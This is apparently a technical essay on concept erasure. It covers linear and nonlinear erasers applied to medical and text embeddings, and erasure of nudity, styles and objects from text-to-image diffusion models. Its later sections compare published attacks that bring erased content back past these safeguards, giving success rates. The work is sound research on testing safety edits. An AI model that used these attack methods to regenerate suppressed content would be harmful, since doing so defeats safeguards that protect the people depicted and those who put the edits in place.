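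Four of the five patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, as does one of the five without, so $\beta = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The original embedding is the pair $(D, Z)$, where $D$ is 1 for a pneumothorax, $Z$ is 1 for a tube, and each is 0 otherwise. The covariances of $D$ and $Z$ with the tube label are 0.15 and 0.25. A linear score $aD + bZ$ has zero covariance with the label only if $0.15a + 0.25b = 0$, so after LEACE every linear score is a multiple of $D - 0.6Z$, plus a constant. The ideal release would keep $D$ and drop $Z$.

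| Patients | Pneumothorax | Tube | Ideal release: $D$ | After LEACE: $D - 0.6Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | no | yes | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with a tube | | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean without a tube | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The LEACE release passes the global check because its mean is 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for those without. But among the five patients with a pneumothorax, the four with a tube score 0.4 and the one without a tube scores 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score who has a tube. The ideal release, which contains only the diagnosis, fails the global check.

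The general argument takes a few lines. Take a linear score $s$ whose average depends only on the diagnosis: $g_1$ for patients with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ for the others, tube or no tube. A share $\pi_1$ of the tube patients have a pneumothorax, so their average score is $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0)$. The same calculation for the other patients uses $\pi_0$, and the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{tube}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{no tube}] = \beta\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

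Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if $\beta \neq 0$, then $g_1 = g_0$ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. So when the task and the attribute are associated, an embedding that keeps a linear task signal can't be linearly guarded both globally and within each diagnosis group.

A more powerful global eraser, which makes the embedding fully independent of the attribute, doesn't help. He et al. prove a parallel result for such erasers: if the embedding still carries information about an associated task, it must leak the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. Independence isn't enough even when the diagnosis and the attribute aren't associated. Suppose diagnosis and tube were two independent coin flips, and the hospital released only whether they matched. That alone wouldn't help anyone guess the tube, but anyone who also knew the diagnosis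 could work it out.

### Two audits that passed

For the real radiographs, He and colleagues computed embeddings of 768 numbers with RAD-DINO, a network trained on other chest radiographs. They split the data by patient and kept the attackers' training data separate from the eraser's. Each attack used the better of two classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For conditional leakage, they also gave the attacker the true diagnosis, measured its AUROC within each of the two diagnosis groups, and averaged the results.

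| AUROC | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

(TC-LEACE is their own eraser, described below.)

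After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it must. A more careful hospital might compare the attack's score of 0.804 with the ceiling of 0.886, which reflects what the diagnosis alone reveals about tubes. This audit also passed, because the attack scored below the ceiling. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could pick out tubes with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). That is above the 0.578 threshold for a real effect, which He and colleagues had set using attackers trained on shuffled labels.

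An attack that scores above the ceiling proves that the embedding leaks something beyond the diagnosis, and the raw embeddings, at 0.934, would have failed for that reason. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out such a leak. In this collection, a random tube patient and a random patient without a tube have different diagnoses about 80% of the time. The overall AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the attacker ranks patients with different diagnoses, and LEACE disrupts that ranking.

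The ten patients show the same effect. An attacker who ranks them by $D - 0.6Z$ orders 16 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.64, which is below the ceiling of 0.80. Within each diagnosis group, the attacker can identify every tube from the same score.

The theorem probably explains little of the 0.771, since it concerns linear information and the linear attacker reached only 0.606. Most of the leak is nonlinear, and no linear eraser is guaranteed to remove it. Part of the 0.606 is finite-sample error. When He and colleagues removed this error by fitting LEACE on the released embeddings themselves, the linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. Global erasure leaves this remainder even when its guarantee holds exactly on the released embeddings.

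Part of the evidence also depends on a small number of images. Each test fold has only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, yet comparisons involving them carry about half the weight in the conditional AUROC. He and colleagues had also explored these data before fixing their hypotheses.

Post-hoc orthogonalization, an existing defence that other researchers had proposed for chest radiograph embeddings, made matters worse. It subtracts the average difference between the groups from each patient's embedding. This raised the neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical network. The ten-patient example suggests why. If the embedding had contained only $D$, subtracting the average difference of 0.6 from every tube patient would have produced $D - 0.6Z$, adding information about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

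### Erasing within each diagnosis

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) instead computes the covariance between embedding and tube status separately in each diagnosis group and removes the resulting directions, of which there are at most two. This gives a single affine map for all patients, so the hospital can apply it to a new image without knowing the diagnosis. The closest earlier method, from *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026), fits a separate LEACE projection for each task label and has to predict the label to choose one.

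We can check the new guarantee as easily as the old one, by comparing the average embeddings with and without a tube within each diagnosis group. For the ten patients, TC-LEACE removes $Z$ and keeps $D$, which is the ideal release.

On the radiographs, TC-LEACE's main advantage over LEACE was that it left the pneumothorax detector more useful. LEACE had lowered the linear detector's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. The table of ten patients shows why LEACE lowers it more. The largest groups are patients with both conditions and patients with neither, and LEACE shrinks the gap between their scores from 1 to 0.4, a factor of $1-\beta$. Real scores are noisy, so many of these pairs then end up in the wrong order. On CANDID-PTX, the linear detector's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 under LEACE.

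A chest drain can give a pneumothorax classifier a bad shortcut. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that one such classifier did far worse on patients without a drain, who still need treatment. Removing this shortcut may explain part of LEACE's lower score, but it can't explain all of it, because TC-LEACE also beat LEACE when He and colleagues compared only images without tubes (0.854 against 0.808).

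TC-LEACE gave almost no more privacy than LEACE here. Its conditional AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.771 for LEACE, and the linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 examples of a tube without a pneumothorax, so its guarantee carried over poorly to new patients in that group. When He and colleagues fitted it on the released embeddings, the linear attacker fell to chance, scoring 0.502 and 0.483 in the two groups.

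TC-LEACE also gives up global guardedness on purpose, because it keeps the association that runs through the diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the overall attack would see 0.857 for TC-LEACE and 0.804 for LEACE, and would recommend LEACE.

To test whether these results depend on the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, the face photographs from the previous section, which have labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They chose 100 pairs of a task and a "sensitive" attribute in advance, and 85 had enough images in every combination. The values of $|\beta|$ ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest for smiling and high cheekbones. Across the four networks they tested, the average conditional AUROC after LEACE ranged from 0.860 to 0.900, and over 90% of the original conditional leakage remained.

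The advantage of TC-LEACE was much less general. Among the third of the 85 pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear detector's loss on pairs of images that differed in the sensitive attribute. Among the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A hospital can tell beforehand which case it is in by using a formula based on $\beta$ and the raw embeddings. The formula predicted this part of LEACE's loss well on CelebA ($R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.96) and somewhat overestimated it on the radiographs (0.146 predicted, 0.128 measured).

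### The checker was right

LEACE met its policy on the fitting data, so a checker would have been right to accept the proof. But the policy required only that no linear reader could find the tube in the population as a whole, and the hospital needed a guarantee that no reader, linear or not, could find it among patients with the same diagnosis. Under Necula and Lee's proof-carrying scheme, the hospital would have written the policy itself, but here the policy was built into the eraser.

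Software verification has the same problem. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and prove it correct. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Every proof still passed, because nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Specification errors like this are not rare. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier project that found ten in six verified systems, each of which would have let an incorrect program pass.

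Those errors suggest an easy way to test a policy before relying on it. The user can try to invent a bad result that would pass and a good one that would fail. In the hospital's case, a table of ten patients is enough to provide both.

A defender of LEACE can fairly reply that global erasure never guaranteed anything more. The *LEACE* paper proves that global guardedness is equivalent to statistical parity for linear predictors, meaning that every linear score has the same average in each group. This doesn't guarantee equal averages among people with the same task label. Some users may want exactly this kind of parity. The company that ranks job applicants, for example, might well want men and women to have the same average score.

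The reply is right about the theorem, but it's easy to read more into the theorem than it proves. The paper's own fairness test measured the gender gap in how often a classifier recognised members of each profession, such as nurses. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The same guarantee applied both before and after refitting, so it can't have been what kept the gap small.

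Some hospitals might object to imputation as well, and Stadler and colleagues warn that even inferences from the task label alone can harm people. But global erasure didn't stop imputation on the radiographs. After LEACE, He and colleagues trained a neural network only to detect pneumothorax, and its scores still ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost exactly the ceiling. A hospital that can't accept imputation shouldn't release embeddings from which anyone can predict the diagnosis.

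## Erasure against nonlinear readers

The exact check for linear erasure can accept data that still reveals the class to a nonlinear reader. This happens if we swap the labels of two points in the four-point example, so that class 0 is at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and class 1 is at (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both classes have mean (1, 1), so both coordinates have zero covariance with the label, and LEACE leaves the points unchanged. But the product $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$ is 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1, so its sign always gives the class.

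The check was correct, since linear guardedness concerns only readers that take a weighted sum of the coordinates. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the class, because each is 0 half the time in both classes. The class depends on how the two combine, which a small neural network can easily learn.

### Independence

To defeat every reader, the erased representation $r(X)$ must be statistically independent of the concept $Z$, meaning it has the same distribution in every class. Anything a reader computes from it also has the same distribution in every class, so no reader can beat the constant guess.

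It is easy to confirm on the fitting data that the means are equal, but not that the representations are independent of the labels. Almost every vector in a table of real representations occurs only once, so a reader that memorised the table would get nearly every label right. A claim of independence therefore has to be about the distribution that produced the data, which nobody observes directly.

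Failed probes can't establish erasure against nonlinear readers either. Suppose ten fixed probes each output yes or no. Together they sort all possible representations into at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups, so some group contains two different points. If every example of class 0 were at one of these points and every example of class 1 at the other, all ten probes would do no better than a constant guess, even though the classes don't overlap.

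Probes that learn from labelled examples would easily detect this pattern, but they can miss others. Suppose 1,000 coordinates are each 0 or 2 at random, and the class is 1 if an odd number of a secret set of 20 equal 2. (With two coordinates, both in the set, this is the crossed example above.) Any 19 of the 20 together give no information about the class. Finding only some of them therefore wouldn't improve a network's predictions, and a network trained by gradient descent would almost certainly stay at chance accuracy. But someone who suspected such a rule could find all 20 from little more than 1,000 labelled examples by solving linear equations modulo 2.

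### Information that nobody can read

An eraser could encrypt each concept label with the same secret key, mixing in fresh random numbers each time, and store the result in a few coordinates of the representation. The representation would still contain all the label information, because anyone with the key could recover every label. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient program without the key could do noticeably better than guessing, even after studying millions of encrypted labels alongside the true ones. Training a probe on labelled representations is an attack of this kind, so every probe that is feasible to train would fail.

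By the standard of independence, the concept is still present. Throwing the key away doesn't change that, because a search through all possible keys would eventually find it. (The result would be different if the eraser flipped a separate coin for each example to decide whether to reverse the label, and then forgot the coins. The stored labels would then be independent of the true ones.)

Whether an encrypted concept counts as erased depends on the purpose. A company that wants its ranking model to ignore gender can probably accept encryption, because the model can't act on a label it can't decode. If a hospital publishes embeddings, calling the concept erased seems wrong, because the files stay public and a leaked key or broken cipher could reveal the concept for every patient years later.

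A weaker version of this already occurs in practice, with the editing formula as the key. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested how well new probes could tell toxic prompts from harmless ones using the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, where chance is 50%. The probes scored 86.8% on the original states and 71.3% after MiMiC, a steering method that matches the mean and covariance of the two classes. But MiMiC's map is invertible, and new probes scored 84.9% after it was undone. Undoing a map can't add information, so the 71.3% partly measured how hard the edited states were to learn from.

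### Matching more than the means

One response to the crossed example is to equalise the covariances as well. Avitan and colleagues partly do this in MANCE++, the strongest version of their eraser, which applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. In the crossed example, the covariance between the two coordinates is 1 in class 0 and −1 in class 1, so this step would detect the difference, though in two dimensions it would also remove everything else. It would miss a three-coordinate version of the odd-or-even rule, because both classes have the same means and covariances.

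The main loop of MANCE then uses a nonlinear probe to guide its edits. For each representation, it finds the main directions in which the nearest unedited representations vary. It moves the representation only along those directions, and by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. Avitan and colleagues expect edits that stay close to natural representations to do less damage to other concepts. The loop can remove only what one of its probes has detected, so a signal that those probes cannot learn will remain.

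Kernel methods compare whole distributions instead. If we add the product $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$ to the crossed example as a third coordinate, its covariance with the label is −½, so a linear check can detect the dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this to an infinite family of smooth functions by adding up the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the label. For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one below, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the label are independent.

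Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) built an eraser based on HSIC, which they describe in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Obliviator trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original representation. It then rearranges the output to make useful information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps.

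Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used a close relative, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their eraser, LEOPARD, looks for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution. For points $x, x'$ from one class and $y, y'$ from the other,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

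The kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are, and $\sigma$ sets the distance at which similarity fades. The formula compares similarity within classes to similarity between classes. With two classes and a standard encoding of the labels, HSIC is a constant multiple of this quantity.

In the crossed example, the two points of a class are a squared distance of 8 apart, and points of different classes are 4 apart. If these four points are the whole distribution, then

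$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \big(1 + e^{-4/\sigma^2}\big) - 2e^{-2/\sigma^2} = \big(1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}\big)^2.$$

This is positive for every $\sigma$, so the measure detects what the covariance missed. But its value is a poor guide to how readable the class is. It is 0.75 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.000025 for $\sigma = 20$, although the class is perfectly readable in both cases. Shrinking all the representations by a factor of 20 has the same effect as widening the kernel, so an eraser could drive the score towards zero without removing anything. Akbari and colleagues rescale each representation to prevent this, and Saillenfest and Lemberger set $\sigma$ from the average distance between points.

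An exact zero would prove independence only if it were computed from the true distribution. An estimate from a finite sample generally isn't exactly zero, even when the representation and the concept are independent. Obliviator also approximates the kernel with random features and isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem.

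### Exact independence for a known, finite distribution

In one setting, a short check covers every reader. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that their probabilities are known, and that no representation occurs in more than one class. Its "perfect erasure functions" map every class to the same outputs with the same probabilities.

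In the crossed example, keeping the first coordinate and dropping the second erases the class, because the output is then 0 or 2 with probability ½ in both classes. To check this, it is enough to compare each output's probability in the two classes. The paper also proves that the information an erased representation keeps about the original is at most the uncertainty about the original that remains once the class is known, or $H(X \mid Z)$ bits. That limit is one bit here, and the first coordinate reaches it. If the classes don't match up one to one, the function picks its output at random with suitable probabilities, which still makes the output exactly independent of the class but loses more information.

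The probabilities of embeddings from a real language model are unknown, so the paper estimates them from samples, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. The paper then trains a classifier to measure the information that remains. This gives a lower bound on that information, but certifying erasure would require an upper bound.

The limit on retained information can also mislead users about how useful the output will be. When all representations within a class are equally likely and the classes are the same size, any one-to-one pairing between the classes, even a random one, reaches the limit. An eraser could give a female nurse and a male pilot the same output, which would not reveal the person's profession. The output would still retain as much mutual information as possible, because someone who knew the gender and the pairing could recover the original.

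### A guarantee for the ideal optimum

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) proposes a method for continuous representations and proves a theorem about it. An encoder turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder estimates the original from the code and the concept label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and concept. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

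By the theorem, if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code is "perfectly nonlinearly guarded", meaning that it contains no information about the concept and as much as possible about everything else. The proof also requires the representation's other content to be independent of the concept, but gender and profession are rarely independent.

The theorem assumes independence, so its contribution is the result about preserving everything else. It gives no reason to think that a particular trained encoder has reached independence. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees describe codes that meet the ideal conditions, not the codes that training on a finite sample will find.

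It also tested whether its own codes were independent, using held-out tweets with race labels (which really record dialect). A permutation test computes the HSIC between codes and labels, then shuffles the labels 500 times and computes it again each time. If the true value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. The paper ran this on 20 separate samples of each size:

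| Tweets per sample | Rejections, first dataset | Rejections, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Independent codes would produce about one rejection in 20 at every sample size. The trained codes therefore still depend on race, but only weakly, since their HSIC was at least 67 times lower than that of the original representations. An auditor with only 1,000 tweets would not have detected this dependence, so a passed test is hard to interpret without the sample size.

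### How the erasers did against probes

The three further kinds of probe that the same paper trained on its codes gave these results across all its datasets:

| Accuracy (%) | Gender, biographies | Race, first tweet dataset | Race, second tweet dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Kernel machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
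| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

The permutation test rejected independence in half of the large samples from the dataset in the last column, although the accuracy there suggests nearly complete erasure. Accuracy can miss a leak when one class is much more common. Suppose a code split the tweets into two equal groups, and the larger class had a probability of 53% in one and 73% in the other. The best guess would be the larger class in both groups, so accuracy would stay at 63% despite the leak. A measure that uses the probe's confidence, such as AUROC or cross-entropy, could reveal it.

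Saillenfest and Lemberger's results also depend on the measure. On biographies, one version of LEOPARD lowered the accuracy of gender probes to 54.1%, against a baseline of 53.5%, while the older eraser FaRM left it at 58.8%. But they also measured description length, which reflects how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy, and by that measure FaRM had erased gender more thoroughly. LEOPARD also lowered accuracy at predicting the profession from 80.0% to 54.1%. On a dataset of tweets, race probes still reached 57.2%, against a baseline of 50%.

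Saillenfest and Lemberger used only neural networks from a standard software library as probes. They measured 56.4% for KRaM, another older eraser, which is about three points above the baseline. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and four other erasers on biographies with a broader set of probes, and even the best of the five was about eight points above chance. The two teams may have implemented KRaM differently, so the difference in probes may not explain the whole gap.

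Akbari and colleagues train a neural network from three random starts and a kernel machine with seven settings, then take the highest accuracy among these ten probes, which is a much harder test than a single network. However, they keep running Obliviator until these probes are close to chance, so the final score is partly the intervention's measure of its own success, like the adversary's 49.0% in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. They also tried a deeper network and random forests afterwards, and these did no better than the original ten probes.

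The teams also summarise repeated runs differently. Akbari and colleagues report the worst of their runs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains each eraser from five random starts and reports the one with the best balance of erasure and usefulness. It does the same for competing methods, so the comparison is fair, but a user who trains the eraser once should expect a somewhat worse result.

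### When the probe is at fault

In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, a simpler eraser appeared to have succeeded because neural-network probes scored at chance. A kernel machine using the same representations scored about 80%. When the team reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural-network probes, the probes did about as well as the kernel machine. The concept was still in the original representations, but the first probes had failed to learn it.

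Akbari and colleagues suggest also checking a probe's accuracy on its training data. If even a flexible network can't memorise the labels, the classes probably overlap. This is useful evidence, but a network can also fail to fit data because its training went badly, as the episode with the kernel machine shows.

An independent tester should therefore vary the kind of probe and its scale, not only the random start. The seven kernel machines, for example, range from ones that draw smooth boundaries to ones that react to very small distances. The tester should also transform the representations before training the probe, by reducing their dimensions, rescaling them or inverting the eraser's published map. Repeating the test with increasing amounts of data also helps, since a leak that is invisible in 1,000 examples may be obvious in 5,000.

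The tester also needs to know what the probes can detect. The permutation test rejected independence in all 20 samples of the original, unedited representations at every size, so it can detect a strong signal. To check for weak or hard-to-detect signals, a tester could plant some in the erased representations, such as a faint version of the crossed pattern, and see which ones the probes recover. If the probes miss a planted signal, their failure to find gender is no evidence against gender information hidden in the same way.

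## Removing a concept from an image generator

The erasers in the previous sections are meant to hide a concept from anyone who reads a network's representations. With an image generator, the aim is usually to stop the network from producing certain content, such as nudity, an artist's style or a copyrighted character.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over several dozen steps. At each step, a denoising network predicts the noise in the current image. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that steer this prediction. An eraser fine-tunes one of these two parts so that the model no longer generates images of the concept.

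ESD is a widely used example. Let $\epsilon_0(x \mid c)$ be the original network's noise prediction for a noisy image $x$ when the prompt is the concept $c$, and $\epsilon_0(x \mid \varnothing)$ its prediction for an empty prompt. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, explain, ESD trains the network to predict the following when the prompt is $c$:

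$$\epsilon_0(x \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(x \mid c) - \epsilon_0(x \mid \varnothing)\big), \qquad \eta > 0.$$

The bracket is the effect of the concept's name on the prediction. ESD reverses this effect, so the prompt "Van Gogh" now steers the picture away from Van Gogh. But the target only covers the network's response to the name, so other inputs may still produce the kind of picture that the name used to produce.

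### The usual score

Developers usually measure success by generating images from ordinary prompts and counting how often a detector finds the concept. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) tested their eraser of the same name on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that most of this research uses. They used 4,703 prompts from a collection that tends to produce inappropriate images. The detector NudeNet made 743 detections in the original model's images and 17 after erasure.

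The score depends heavily on the detector and the prompts. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, stopped using the NudeNet detector for their main results because it often flagged censored or non-explicit images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, used it and counted exposed feet, bellies and armpits as nudity. By their count, the eraser AdvUnlearn let nudity through in 17% of ordinary images, while Miksa and colleagues measured 1% with other prompts.

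Some developers also use this score to tune the erasure method. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes testing different edit strengths until the score falls below a threshold, and warns that a low score can give a "false sense of security".

A broken model can also get a perfect erasure score. When Li and colleagues used the eraser SAeUron to remove Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from every test image, but so did the apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs that the model should still have drawn. Miksa and colleagues report almost normal image quality for SAeUron after nudity erasure, so Li and colleagues may have run it with poor settings.

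### Three attacks on the same erasers

An attack searches for an input that brings the erased concept back, and its success rate is the share of attempts in which the detector finds the concept. Miksa and colleagues compared erasers under three published attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell look for unusual prompts. Concept Inversion looks for a vector to use in place of a word, so it isn't limited to existing words.

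| Images with nudity (%) | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 74.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 66.3 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 86.3 |
| BARRIER | 3.2 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO tie on ordinary prompts and score similarly under both prompt attacks, but they differ by 62 percentage points under Concept Inversion. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/95, so each was probably measured on 95 images. In that case 1.1% is a single image, and the true rate could be nearly 6%, which is still far below 66%.

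BARRIER comes with a mathematical bound on how much the edit can change a layer's response to content that the model should keep. Miksa and colleagues state clearly that the bound doesn't measure whether the concept is gone, so it can't certify erasure.

### Does the training explain the pattern?

AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, alternating between finding an altered prompt that brings the concept back and training the model to resist it. The altered prompts stay close to the one that names the concept, whereas Concept Inversion can move far from it. STEREO also alternates between attack and erasure. Miksa and colleagues, who took their test set-up from the STEREO paper, say STEREO's low rates are to be expected because the method was optimised against these attacks.

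MACE complicates this explanation because it involves no adversarial training, yet it also does well under Ring-A-Bell and fails 66.3% of the time under Concept Inversion. So part of the gap exists because Concept Inversion is a stronger attack. In this table, adversarial training seems to explain AdvUnlearn's low rates better than its high one, since AdvUnlearn does far better than MACE under UnlearnDiffAtk but no better under Concept Inversion.

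The cleanest evidence comes from training the same eraser with and without attacks. Zhang and colleagues did this with ESD and found that training with attacks lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 73% to 43%, but image quality also became much worse. The experiment used only a prompt attack, so it doesn't show whether the protection extends to other kinds of attack.

Results for Van Gogh's style suggest that it extends only partly. In tests of seven attacks by Xiang and colleagues, AdvUnlearn's failure rate was at most 2% under the five prompt attacks, 44% under Concept Inversion and 68% under TINA+, which uses no text. STEREO's rates were 0%, 4% and 46%. *SuMa* (2025) likewise describes AdvUnlearn as vulnerable to Concept Inversion, and STEREO as resistant but with some loss of image quality.

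Without any erasure, TINA+ produced Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases, so AdvUnlearn made little difference to it. This is probably because of where the edit is made. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder, which leaves the denoising network unchanged, so an attack that needs no text can largely avoid the edited part. *TEA* (2026) concludes that erasers in the text encoder are more robust to attack, but all three attacks in that comparison work through prompts.

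Xiang and colleagues' eraser, VisualErase, had a 0% failure rate under all seven attacks. It also trains the model's response to an empty prompt, which TINA+ uses for its attack, and Xiang's team had developed TINA+ too. The result is impressive, but an attack designed by someone else after seeing VisualErase would be a harder test.

### Five attacks and nine erasers

Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison, averaged over six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. Three of their five attacks change the prompt. RECALL adds an image to it, and IVO changes the noise from which the picture starts. These are the success rates for four of the nine erasers:

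| Success rate (%) | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.5 | 6.9 | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.7 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| STEREO | 2.9 | 2.9 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| CeFlune | 0.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

STEREO had held up against Concept Inversion but fails at least half the time under the last two attacks. Its average failure rate across all five attacks is 28%, which would mislead a user who expects a particular attack.

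Li and colleagues developed both IVO and CeFlune, so another team needs to confirm their ranking. IVO also generates 30 images per prompt and counts as successful if the detector finds the concept in any of them. If an eraser let the concept through in 1% of ordinary images, the concept would appear at least once in 30 independent images 26% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{30}$), even without an attack. Still, RECALL, which other researchers developed, had about the same average success rate as IVO.

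CeFlune had the lowest average failure rate, but it was not always the most robust. After 100 steps of further training on Van Gogh-style pictures, the style reappeared in every test image from the CeFlune model, while AdvUnlearn still suppressed it in 72.5% of its images.

### Searching inside the erased model

Another way to test an eraser is to intervene on the model's activations. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable.

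Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the original model. They then compared the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same pavement, and selected 30 features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They added these features' directions to the erased model's activations while it generated new scenes, without changing its weights or the prompts.

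They planned to audit 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasers. They first checked that each eraser worked on ordinary prompts, but the erasers failed on about a fifth of the candidate images. This left too few usable images for 11 combinations, so they audited the other 67.

As a control, they added equally strong directions from randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the detector found it significantly more often than in this control and the difference was at least 20 percentage points. They recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted material. A second control, which used features that the eraser had left mostly intact, recovered the concept in 3 of the 67, compared with 22 for the weakened features at the same places in the network.

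The figure of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted a combination if either worked. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37. They had also seen some test results while developing the method, and they describe these results as exploratory.

They therefore fixed the method and ran it on fresh scenes for one combination, cats erased by a method called UCE. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 with random features. This fell short of their 20-point threshold and was far below the 76% rate for the same combination in the exploratory work. The new prompts partly explain the drop, since even the original model produced a detectable cat in only 21 of 48 images. In a pilot on another image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the detector found cats in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 with random features, which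 is weak evidence.

Human judgments support the cat result. Detectors sometimes detect a cat in images that show only patches of cat fur, so three people judged whether each image showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene. By majority vote, 10 of 20 images passed with the selected features and 1 of 20 passed with random ones.

Each combination took about an hour and a half on four A100 GPUs, so all 67 took roughly 400 GPU-hours. An outsider could feasibly repeat one test, but would need the weights of both the original and the erased model.

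### What an attack can show

A successful attack finds an input that still produces the concept, which refutes the claim that the model can no longer draw it. If the attacker publishes the input and the random seed, anyone with the model can check the result by regenerating the picture.

When an attack brings back an erased concept, it doesn't always show that the model retained the concept, because some attacks supply information about it. The directions in Shi and colleagues' audit came from the original model. When they added an early version of the cat directions with a prompt for a dog, the detector found cats in 29 of 40 images. The erased model may have drawn those cats partly from information in the directions. Running the same intervention on a generator trained without any images of cats would help settle this.

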